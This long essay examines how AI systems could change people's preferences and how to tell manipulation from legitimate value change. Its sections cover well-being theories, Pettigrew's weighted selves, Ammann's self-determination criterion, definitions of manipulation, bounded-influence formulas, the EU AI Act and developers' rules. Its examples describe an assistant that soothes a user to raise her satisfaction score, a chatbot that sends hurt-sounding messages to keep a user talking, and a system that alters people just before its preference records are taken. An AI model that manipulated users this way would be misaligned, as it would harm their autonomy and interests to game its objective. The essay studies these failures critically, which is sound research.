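The philosopher David Velleman gives another reason not to add up a life's moments. In *Well-Being and Time*, he argues that the value of a period depends on how its events fit together, as in a story, so it can't be the sum of how well each moment went. Idris's two hard years gain value from what he made of them, and Ruth's visits led to something further. Forty years of lying still contain almost no events that fit together in this way, however pleasant each year is.

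### Desires as debts

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, points out that if satisfying any want is good for you, you could easily improve your life by acquiring a strong wish not to have a headache and then not having one. He replies that most people dislike headaches but feel neutral about their absence. On his view, people benefit only from getting what they feel positively about.

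Some philosophers, including Christoph Fehige, hold that satisfying a desire only returns a person to where they would have been without it, while leaving it unsatisfied makes them worse off. Fehige calls this view antifrustrationism. On this view, an addict gains nothing overall from having cravings and satisfying them, and the addiction is bad overall because it frustrates the addict's wish to be free of the drug.

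It handles Vera's case much less well. Suppose that as a baker she has ten equally strong desires, seven of them satisfied, and the machine replaces all ten with ten new ones, all satisfied.

| | Adding up | Counting only frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Vera as a baker | 7 − 3 = 4 | −3 |
| Vera after the rewiring | 10 | 0 |

Antifrustrationists can deny that the new desires benefit the baker, but they have to count the loss of her three frustrated ones as a gain. They would have to say the same if the machine skipped the second step and left her wanting nothing. They could avoid this by continuing to count her ten original desires after the machine has deleted them, which would give lying still a score of −10. But then Idris's old wish to climb and Ruth's wish to become a partner in her firm would count against their lives for as long as they lived.

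### Wanting what is available

Idris's new wants are an example of adaptive preferences. Schulz (2014) describes these as cases in which people change what they want to match the world, instead of changing the world to match what they want. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which made the idea famous, is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster objected that the fox's tastes change through an unconscious process that makes whatever is out of reach seem worse. He distinguished this from character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want less.

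The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the oppression of women. People with little hope of a better life often learn to be content with what they have, so a government that measured well-being by satisfied preferences would conclude that the poorest people needed little help. Sen and Nussbaum argued that it should look instead at *capabilities*, meaning what people are really able to do and be, such as eating well or taking part in public life. By this measure, Idris has still lost something, and his town has a reason to build ramps however cheerful he is. Ruth has lost little if she is free to leave the convent. Vera's case is harder to judge because her arms and voice still work, so in one sense she could bake and sing tomorrow. She has lost capabilities only if a real opportunity to do something includes being able to want to do it.

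Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner's test is the person's own appraisal of the preference, and both Idris and Ruth pass it. Idris can admit that he stopped wanting to climb because he had to, and still think that coaching is worth doing. It would be strange to tell him that he should have kept longing to climb.

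Vera also endorses her new preference if the machine rewired the standards she uses to appraise her preferences. One could instead ask her before the change, and as a baker she would be horrified. But many climbers would be horrified by Idris's life, and Ruth might have been horrified by hers when she was an ambitious lawyer. Neither the earlier nor the later appraisal matches the common verdict on all three cases.

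The difference between Idris and Vera may be that she could have gone on baking, whereas he couldn't have gone on climbing. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* considers a principle along these lines, that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. In one example, a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons will improve, so her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. The principle supports Idris's adjustment and forbids what the machine did to Vera. It hardly applies to Ruth, since nobody set out to satisfy her by changing her.

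This view would permit a powerful machine to do a lot, though. Because Zinke also applies it to conflicting preferences, the machine would be allowed to change the mind of one of the sisters who want the same house, or turn the village's boaters into anglers. Zinke concedes that preference utilitarianism gives no reason to put existing preferences first. The reason to do so seems to come from the importance of autonomy or identity, which a theory that values only satisfaction leaves out.

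An objective list theorist can reach the common verdict on Vera more directly. Parfit suggests that the list of goods might include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the evils might include being manipulated or losing one's freedom. Vera's life goes badly by almost any such list, despite her delight. But it is hard to decide what belongs on the list. Ruth's life might be very good if the list includes prayer, but largely wasted if it includes true belief and there is no God.

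Some theorists combine the two approaches, so that a life goes well when it contains worthwhile things that the person also wants. On this view, coaching is good for Idris because he loves it and it is worthwhile. But someone still has to list the worthwhile things, and a machine that accepted this view could benefit people by making them love whatever was already on the list.

### Choosing which self will exist

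People can also choose to change their own preferences, and philosophers have asked how they should decide. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who will wish they were unmarried if they marry, and will wish they were married if they don't. He argues that this person should compare how much they would like being married, if they were, with how much they would like being single, if they were, and ignore how they would feel about the life they didn't lead.

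His 2007 paper tests the idea on a harder case. The numbers show how strongly a woman would favour each of two lives, depending on which one she was living:

| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives A | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives B | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist considers a person who will prefer life A to life B whichever one she leads. She would feel indifferent about A while living it but glad of B while living that, so Bykvist concludes that B is better for her, by 6 to 0. Carroll and colleagues use a very similar pattern to argue against real-time reward, because a system that chose B would be acting on a theory of what is good for people, of the kind Bykvist defends.

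Bykvist's theory implies that Vera should enter the machine if she would like lying still more than she likes her present life. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, broadly agrees that when a choice will create one of two selves, prudence favours the one with the higher well-being. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic, so he could resist the conclusion about Vera by denying that hers are. He would then need an account of what makes an attitude someone's own. He also says that his theory doesn't deal with creating new desires and satisfying them.

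Heathwood accepts the uncomfortable result that satisfying an implanted preference can be good for a person. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. The offer includes a "complacency pill", taken from Bricker's *Prudence* (1980), that will gradually make you want them all. You can never go back, but you will have far more of what you then want than you would have had in your old life. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you. He argues that judging it by your actual desires would have odd results, because the same life would be worse for you if you declined it but better if you accepted. It would also mean that someone with no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine was better off with their usual dull dinner, even if they would have loved the new food.

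He adds that he would refuse the offer, and that refusing doesn't seem irrational, since people can reasonably care about things besides their own well-being. He leaves open what exactly would justify the refusal. If he is right, a machine that maximised everyone's well-being would give the pill to people who had good reason to refuse it.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether anyone can make the comparison Bykvist requires. You can't know what some experiences are like, such as having a first child, until you have had them, and they may also change what you care about. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that this is a problem for decision theory, which can justify a choice only by starting from how much the person values each outcome. Paul argues that in these cases the person can't know this. She suggests asking instead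 whether you want to find out who you would become. On this view, Vera could reasonably refuse the machine because she doesn't care to find out. She couldn't learn much from seeing forty contented people lying beside it, because the machine would have made them contented with whatever they got.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard is more interested in gradual change. A student may take a music course because she hopes to love music that she can't yet appreciate. She sees some of its value, knows there is more to see, and works towards seeing it. Ruth's repeated visits to the convent fit this description well, but Vera's change doesn't, even if she signs up for it. Vera does nothing to learn what is good about lying still, and has no chance to discover partway through that it is less valuable than she hoped.

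### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends the weighted average that Carroll and colleagues considered for Bob by treating a person's successive selves as a group. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes the present self as temporarily holding the power to decide for all of them, and therefore obliged to consider their values too. For three selves, the value of an option is

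U = α₀U₀ + α₁U₁ + α₂U₂

where U₀, U₁ and U₂ are how much the past, present and future self value the life that results, and the weights α₀, α₁ and α₂ add up to 1.

His main example is Aneri, who is choosing between working as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She doesn't much like the conformity that police work demands, but research on new recruits suggests that she would come to value it. With Pettigrew's numbers and equal weights, the options compare as follows:

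| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, she should join the police. Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, and calls the problem the Stoic Objection. In a harsher version, someone living under an oppressive regime can either make it somewhat less oppressive or learn to love it. With equal weights, they should learn to love it if they could love it enough. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and questions how far someone really holds a value if they would give it up so readily for one that is easier to satisfy.

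He therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from one's present ones. Aneri should join the police only if her future self gets more than a quarter of the weight. This approach also protects Vera, because the values of the self who wants only to lie still are extremely far from those she has as a baker.

The protection depends on how fast the weight falls. If Aneri's future self valued police work at k instead of 18, she would join whenever that self's weight was more than

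4 / ( k − 2 )

A weight of just over 4 per cent would be enough at 102, and 0.4 per cent would be enough at 1,002. If a machine could increase Vera's love of lying still without limit, any fixed weight, however small, would eventually be enough. Pettigrew expects the weights of extreme future selves to shrink enough to prevent this, but he gives no formula that guarantees it.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the theory leaves the weights given to different selves largely open, so it doesn't settle what people should do in hard cases. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now, knowing that he will later want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to his present ones favours the charity. But Burri imagines a Fernanda who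 wants the portraits now and will want to give the money away when she retires. The same weighting favours her portraits, though it seems reasonable to give more weight to the better person she will become. It also counts against Ruth's future as a nun, whether or not the convent would be good for her.

### Accepting the rewired world

A hedonist can accept all this and still say that Vera is better off, because she has forty years of delight. Others' horror may come from imagining themselves on the floor with their present tastes, bored and stiff. Parfit describes a subtler hedonism, in which the better experience is the one the person prefers. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On this view, he was right to refuse them as long as he had that preference, but if a machine had removed it, he could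 have enjoyed the euphoria.

Some preference utilitarians may accept the rewired world as well. Zinke imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes everyone's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everybody passionately wants it to be even. Nothing in preference utilitarianism itself rules out using the machine. Zinke finds it counterintuitive that people should have to plug themselves and everyone else in, but does not object if readers disagree.

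Anyone who accepts it because it maximises total satisfaction has the same reason to accept Wei Dai's version, in which the system replaces people, including Vera, with new people who are easier to satisfy.

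## Telling manipulation from legitimate value change

Theories of well-being have trouble separating Vera from Ruth because they look mainly at where each woman ended up, but one can also look at how she got there. Few people would want to forbid every way of changing someone's values. Parents send children to school partly so that they will come to care about things that bore them now, and people pay therapists to help them want different things. An AI system that obeyed a ban on changing anyone's values could not do the work of a teacher or a therapist. It probably couldn't talk to people at all, since almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They add that a program that chooses the order of pupils' maths exercises would be useless if it had no effect on what the pupils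 believed.

### Ammann's criterion

Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one* that human values are malleable. The essay opens a series, *The Value Change Problem*, which adds the premises that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can affect how people's values change and will get better at it. The series concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

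Political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it came to power and how it rules, not because its policies are good. Ammann similarly judges the legitimacy of a value change by the process that produced it rather than by the resulting values. An observer can then assess the change without deciding whether to judge it by the earlier or the later values.

Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the difference between legitimate value change and manipulation. Daniel is bored at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a sect that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, watches whatever a recommender system suggests, and is obsessed with jazz a few weeks later. All three end up with the same taste, so the merits of jazz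 can't explain why Elsa's case is worse. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, whereas the sect took that ability away from Elsa. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for anything either, and the company's interest in revenue shaped the recommendations.

The criterion separates Ruth, who kept choosing to go back to the convent, from Vera, who had no say once the machine had started. It is harder to apply to changes that work only if the person can't stop them. Someone with an addiction might choose a clinic that locks its doors for a month because they know they would otherwise leave early. One could count the original choice as self-determination, but then the criterion needs a further rule about how far people may bind their later selves. Ammann accepts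 that the criterion will sometimes block good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone on earth peaceful, unless everyone had a way to back out.

Self-determination is also hard to judge when people don't know how a choice will change them. A patient may freely take an antidepressant without being warned that it could change what they care about. If it does, it is hard to say that they determined the change. But Paul's argument implies that no warning could fully prepare someone for having a first child. Changes in children's own values are even harder to judge, because children don't choose their schools or their parents. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point and says that a better account would have to deal with education and parenting.

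Preventing legitimate change can also wrong people, even if nobody is trying to hold them back. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a process called value collapse, in which people express a value as a number, such as a student's average grade, and stop noticing what the number leaves out. Because their values guide their attention, they lose the experiences that might have led them to revise the value. A manager who reads job applications may discover halfway through that the firm needs a different sort of person. If an AI system screens the applications by the firm's written criteria instead, it will apply the criteria more consistently, but the manager will never see the application that would have changed them.

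### Incentive and intent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues look for signs of manipulation by AI systems rather than signs of legitimate change. They find that earlier definitions draw on four such signs: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a definition because each has problems.

An influence incentive is the most useful sign of manipulation for engineers, because they can find it in a system's design and sometimes remove it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect incentives to cause a large share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. But a system can fail to learn what its training rewards, and it can manipulate without an incentive. For example, a language model may pick up manipulative language from novels in its training data. Incentives are also too common to identify manipulation by themselves, since the maths program has one too.

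Intent is meant to separate accidents from patterns. During training, a system may try a random action that happens to deceive someone, and never repeat it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they insist that designers remain responsible for what it does. One of the definitions they review, by Hal Ashton, has four conditions:

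- the system could have acted differently;
- it can observe whether the result occurs;
- it foresees that the action will cause the result;
- the result benefits it.

Alice's assistant clearly meets the first condition, and the last if a higher score counts as a benefit. It is harder to establish whether the assistant foresaw anything, because a language model has no separate list of predictions that an investigator could read. Testing its behaviour may be more practical. An investigator could change the situation so that soothing Alice no longer raised her satisfaction, let the assistant adapt, and see whether it found another way to raise it. If it did, its influence on her was probably not an accident.

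Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts of manipulation assume a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. Graff concludes that these cases should not be called manipulation, though the influence may still be objectionable on other grounds.

Others would rather change the concept of manipulation so that it doesn't require intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* gives the example of YouTube's recommender, whose influence on viewers isn't accidental even if nobody intends it, because the system optimises for engagement. *Rethinking Manipulation* applies this to websites, whose design can serve a function that no employee had in mind. Both essays take the "indifference view", on which a manipulator uses whatever method works and doesn't care whether it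 shows the other person any good reasons. Klenk (2023) defends this view in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* against the "vulnerability view", on which a manipulator exploits a weakness. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour and that injustices need not involve intentions.

The indifference view fits Alice's assistant well, because training would have reinforced its soothing replies whether or not she had any reason to stop worrying. But lullabies and the smell of bread in a supermarket also influence people without giving them reasons. The view may therefore need another criterion to avoid classifying too many kinds of influence as manipulation.

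The disagreement is partly about the word "manipulation", since both sides accept that a recommender can wrong people. It matters more for deciding who is responsible. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* calls the algorithm itself the manipulator but places the duty of precaution on the company that releases it. That seems right, because if complainants had to prove an engineer's intention, companies would have a reason not to find out what their systems had learned.

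### Covertness and harm

The most influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses it, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. The account is appealing because people can't consent to influence they don't know about and have little chance of resisting it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence that people know about persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't.

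That division leaves out manipulation that the target notices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among the ordinary tactics of manipulation, and observes that they are rather hard to miss. They aren't coercion in the usual sense either, since a man whose sister nags him into lending her money could have refused. One fix is to require only that the aim be hidden, which would cover the nagging if the brother doesn't know what the money is for. It still wouldn't cover a sister who tells him exactly what she wants and wears him down.

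Covertness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system was trying to change their minds encourages them to say yes, and the system's designers may not know the answer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation because more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

Most people worry about manipulation because it can harm people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Yet some influence looks manipulative and does good. When a government registers everyone as an organ donor unless they opt out, registrations rise sharply, mainly because people don't bother to change the default. If bypassing someone's judgement counts as a harm in itself, then harm is no longer a separate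 sign of manipulation. The definition also leaves open whose judgement counts if the action changed the person's values.

Every ranking influences users somehow, but that doesn't excuse a company that picks a ranking for its influence. Defenders of defaults often make a similar argument, that somebody has to choose one. A cafeteria, for instance, must put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

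### Weak influence on a very large number of people

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) analyse the use of AI to gather people's data and target them with messages, products or content meant to shape their behaviour. Their sufficient condition for manipulation is that the influence changes people's behaviour by undermining their power to decide, for example by preying on their emotions, passing whims or biases. They argue that manipulation need not be covert, because many biases work just as well when people know about them. They think manipulation wrongs people both by overriding their will and by treating them as subordinates whose will one may override.

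They distinguish between two kinds of targeted advertising. Showing climbing boots to climbers is ordinary marketing. Presenting the same boots as a bargain to one person and as a status symbol to another, according to what each finds hard to resist, is more suspect, because customers who learned about it might well refuse to buy. Still, they judge most such advertising a fairly minor wrong to any individual. Manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads people to make much worse choices than they otherwise would have. They judged that online advertising was usually not very likely to succeed and usually did not lead people to much worse choices.

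If a campaign sends tailored messages to 10 million voters, and each message has a 1 in 500 chance of changing a vote, the campaign can expect to change 20,000 votes. That is enough to decide a close election, though no individual voter has much to complain about. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. They argue that an attempt so unlikely to succeed shows less disrespect to the person it sways, and that the serious wrong is the power it gives a few people over whole populations. Stochastic manipulation can also do damage even when it doesn't work, because people tend to think that advertising fools others and not themselves, and citizens who believe their opponents are controlled by someone else have little reason to argue with them.

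None of the four marks covers this, because each describes what a system does to one person. Individual consent doesn't solve the problem either, because 10 million people can each accept a trivial risk without anyone agreeing to the total risk. Benn and Lazar call the result a crisis of legitimacy. They are pessimistic about remedies, because an authority strong enough to control the technology companies would itself hold enormous power over what people see.

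### Five limits on changing someone

*Constructive Alignment* builds its test for manipulation into the system's objective. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, subject to five constraints on how it may change them. Two of these are that it mustn't make their factual beliefs less accurate and that they mustn't regret the outcome.

A third criterion is *inner coherence*. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The system must keep the total conflict between layers over time below some limit. This is meant to bring goals back into line with deeper commitments, as when someone works such long hours to support their family that they hardly see them. But the formula measures only the amount of conflict, so a system can also meet the limit by weakening the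 deeper commitment. Alice's assistant, for example, reduced the conflict between her appetite and her concern for her health by wearing down that concern.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* requires a system to keep a person's options open, including the option to change their mind, when it is unsure what they want. *Constructive Alignment* gives no formula for this requirement.

*Bounded influence* does have a formula. Let θₜ be the person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The system's influence at step t is the distance between the preferences one would expect under each:

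Δ(t) = d( E[ θₜ | π ], E[ θₜ | π₀ ] )

A policy is admissible only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B  and  Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a cap on each step.

Suppose we measure a pupil's interest in history each week on a scale from 0 to 1, with B set at 10 and δ at 0.7. A good course that raises the pupil's interest by 0.3 for 50 weeks uses 15, which exceeds the budget. A craze that raises it by 0.6 for five weeks uses only 3, so it is allowed. Because the budget counts a change at every step while it lasts, it restricts lasting influence most, and that includes most good teaching. Choosing a human teacher as the baseline solves this if the teacher would have had the same effect, because Δ is then zero, but it also lets whoever chooses the baseline largely decide what is allowed.

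The cap limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, although *Constructive Alignment* presents it as a limit on the speed of change. It therefore allows an overnight jump of 0.6 but not a drift of 0.8 over twenty years. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much Δ can grow from one step to the next.

Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss polarisation. Suppose a news feed is equally likely to turn a moderate reader into a left-wing or a right-wing extremist. On a scale from −1 to 1, the expected result is 0, where the reader started, so the feed uses none of its budget. Measuring the distance to each possible outcome first and then averaging would fix this.

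### Five hard cases

The tests are easier to compare on the same cases:

- A teacher spends a year getting a bored class to love poetry. The school judges her by exam results.
- A therapist helps a client who wants to care less about other people's approval.
- An advertiser works out which parents are anxious and shows them frightening films about burglary, to sell alarms.
- A sect befriends lonely people, tells them openly that it hopes to convert them, and gradually cuts them off from everyone else.
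- A companion chatbot, which developers trained to prolong conversations, produces hurt-sounding messages whenever a user tries to log off. He comes to prefer it to his friends.

| Test | Teacher | Therapist | Advertiser | Sect | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person steer or stop it? | Partly, as lessons are compulsory | Yes | Yes | Less and less | Less and less |
| Incentive | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
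| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Covertness | Low | Low | Hidden targeting | Hidden methods | Hidden training goal |
| Harm | No | No | Small | Serious | Depends what it displaces |
| Undermines the power to decide | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent to the person's reasons | No | No | Yes | Not if recruiters are sincere | Yes |
| Small change from an inaction baseline | No | No | Yes | No | No |
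| The person endorses it later | Usually | Usually | Perhaps | Yes, if they stay | Yes |

The entries are judgements, and some would change with the details. Incentive and intent barely separate the cases. A strict limit on change from an inaction baseline misjudges three of them, because it forbids the teacher and the therapist and permits the advertiser. Under the indifference view, a recruiter is not manipulative if they sincerely believe the sect's way of life is good and hope newcomers will see why.

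Benn and Lazar's condition, that the influence undermines the power to decide, comes closest to the common verdict, but it is also the hardest to apply without having already judged the case. If the teacher starts by giving sweets to anyone who learns a poem by heart, she is using a bribe, which arguably bypasses the children's judgement. Most people would forgive her if the sweets led the children to poems they could then enjoy for themselves, but would be less forgiving if she had to keep giving them more and more sweets.

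### When the system produces the endorsement

Later endorsement is an unreliable test of whether a value change was legitimate, because manipulation can produce the endorsement too. A contented sect member passes the no-regret test in *Constructive Alignment* as easily as the converted Bob would, and so does the man with the chatbot. A critic may reply that the member's approval doesn't count because the sect produced it. We could then ask whether the member approves of how the sect formed their judgement, but they may well approve of that too, because the sect has taught them that outsiders think badly. Further questions have the same problem, since the member answers them using standards the sect has already shaped.

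A person's sincere endorsement of a change in their values can be worthless as evidence that the change was good. Suppose people normally endorse 90 per cent of the good changes they go through and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Endorsement is then three times as likely after a good change as after a bad one. If an AI system learns to win endorsement for 90 per cent of the bad changes as well, endorsement becomes equally likely after either, even if everyone who gives it is sincere.

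Asking people before the change avoids this. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask people how much time they would like to spend on it next month, then ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. People asked beforehand don't yet know what they would learn from the change, while people asked afterwards may be repeating what they learned from it. Requiring approval both times would rule out what happened to Vera, but also any change that someone dreaded and later welcomed. And someone who has used the same assistant for years can no longer give an answer that predates its influence.

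Checking whether anyone rejects a change may help distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. If a hundred people try jazz, some will decide it isn't for them. If some other process delights everyone who goes through it, either it suits them all or it has removed their ability to object. An investigator could also explain to users exactly how a system changed them and see whether they still approve. Neither check is conclusive, since a capable system could produce a few convincing dissenters, or users who don't mind having been manipulated.

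Endorsement can count even when someone else helped to produce it. Parents and teachers shape the standards by which adults later judge their own upbringing, and nobody chooses those standards without outside influence. A good upbringing, unlike the sect, leaves people able to criticise it. That is a reason to protect this ability, and not just to record whether people are satisfied.

### What the rules say

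The European Union's AI Act draws the line in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if all of the following hold:

- the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour;
- they do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision";
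- the person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

This is close to Benn and Lazar's condition, with an added requirement of serious harm. The Act's wording is unclear about whether intent is required. The distortion need only be an effect, and the preamble adds that a company need not have intended significant harm, but the techniques must still be "purposefully" manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discussed that word before the EU adopted the final text, proposed reading it in a functional sense, so that a systematic pattern would count but a random accident wouldn't. Financial law also varies on intent. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues,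 market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

The preamble exempts lawful psychological treatment, which covers the therapist, and does not treat common and lawful advertising as harmful manipulation in itself. The companion chatbot is a harder case because a lawyer would have to identify a decision that the user would not otherwise have taken and a significant harm that followed, whereas the user gradually changed in whom he liked to talk to. Article 5 covers a change of values only when it results in distorted behaviour or decisions.

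Developers' own rules go further than the law, though they bind only the developer's models. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids persuasion that exploits "psychological weaknesses", and allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant. It also lists as a warning sign any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing. This test for covert influence has the advantage that a model can apply it before replying. Nagging would pass the test because it is done openly, but the rule against exploiting weaknesses might still prohibit it.

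The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and count psychological manipulation and selective emphasis as forms of steering. This wording raises the dispute about intention again, because if training has made a chatbot good at prolonging conversations, it isn't obvious that the chatbot has an agenda, or that the agenda is its own rather than the company's.

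Anthropic's constitution deals with companionship more directly. It accepts reliance on Claude that users would "endorse on reflection". This protects the man with the chatbot if he reflects by the standards he had before he started using it, but he may well endorse all the time he spends with it by the standards he has now.

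## Idealised preferences and shared values as other targets

The man with the companion chatbot endorses his new life by standards the chatbot helped to form. A designer could ignore that endorsement and ask what the man would want if he knew the facts and had thought them over properly. Philosophers developed such standards long before anyone considered building them into machines. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience and has no stake in the matter. Richard Brandt later called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want.

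Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories based on idealised preferences as a goal for a superintelligence. They start from people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own desires. For example, Mary wants cake but would rather not want it, and Ryan, whose brain injury ended his desire for his wife, would like that desire back. The machine would serve the values such people would hold once their desires no longer conflicted with their views about those desires.

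Two of the advantages they list bear directly on their own case for rewiring people, which rested on incoherent and conflicting preferences. Reflection may remove the contradictions within one person's preferences, so the machine needn't rewrite them. It may also bring different people closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge. (The example assumes that neither does.)

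The best-known proposal is older and covers all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wants. In harder cases, the system has to work out what Fred would want if he knew more, had thought for longer, were closer to the person he wishes he were, and had gone on growing up among other people. It does the same for everyone and acts where the results agree, which is what "coherent" refers to. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever people turned out to want, and he said he might scrap the idea within a year.

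### How a fixed starting point removes the gain

Idealised preferences can take away the reward for changing people if the system works in this order:

1. Before it acts, it records what each person is like.
2. It works out what the recorded person would want with better information and more reflection.
3. It scores possible futures by those wants.
4. If it changes the actual person later, the record stays the same, and so do the wants it derived from the record.

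Making people easier to please therefore adds nothing to the score. Hibbard's corrected formula already had this property, but it also preserved people's mistakes. Suppose Alice thinks that fat is causing her illness when the real cause is salt. With some invented ratings:

| What the assistant does | Alice as she becomes | Alice as she was | Alice as she was, but well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
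| Cuts her fat | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Cuts her salt | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Soothes her | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Only the last column leads the assistant to cut her salt.

However, the protection comes from the date of the record, not from the idealising. If the system takes a fresh record every January, it can gain by altering people in December. Better information may not undo the change. Even if the rewired Vera had every fact about baking and a year to think, she might still want to lie on the floor.

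Yudkowsky wanted the system to protect things that people will predictably come to value, but its own actions would help determine who those people are and what they care about. In 2004 he was still looking for an order of calculation that would avoid an infinite recursion. If the system can choose among the people it might produce, it also regains an incentive to influence what people value.

### Where reflection leads, and who leads it

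The result of reflection may depend on its order. A lawyer like Ruth might stay religious if she spent a year in a convent and then read the arguments against God, but never become religious if she read them before the convent. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions could each lead to an endpoint that is best by its own standard. He doesn't mind which one people reach, as long as it is a good place to live, and he suggests that the procedure could include surveying the endpoints to see whether one stands out. That is a fair answer if all the endpoints are good, but being best by its own standard is no evidence that an endpoint is good, just as a sect member's contentment is no evidence that the sect is good.

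The order matters more if the system chooses it. A system that picks the path and is then scored on satisfying the resulting preferences is like the child who chooses which parent to ask about careers. Yudkowsky's solution is to pose a question with a factual answer, which the system can estimate but not change. This is equivalent to uninfluenceable learning. If the first attempt produced no agreement, he would also allow a small search that varied how far to extrapolate, tried two orders of evaluation, and stopped at an adequate answer. The programmers could make about three attempts. Choosing one of three results would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. By the same measure, a system that could choose among a thousand paths would have about 10 bits.

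Even a fixed procedure has to specify what the simulated person hears. Reflection usually involves other people's arguments, and it matters who makes them and how persuasively. Muehlhauser and Helm think the clause about growing up together is especially open to the question of why anyone should choose this method of extrapolation over another. If the designers leave the arguments, the speakers and the delivery to the system, it could persuade the simulated person without the actual person ever knowing.

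People might also still disagree after reflection. Yudkowsky expects reflection to reduce disagreement because many disputes rest on factual errors or poor thinking, and because hostile wishes tend to cancel out while goodwill towards everyone adds up. In his sketch, a strong, consistent wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. If no coherent wish emerges, the system should fail visibly and do nothing.

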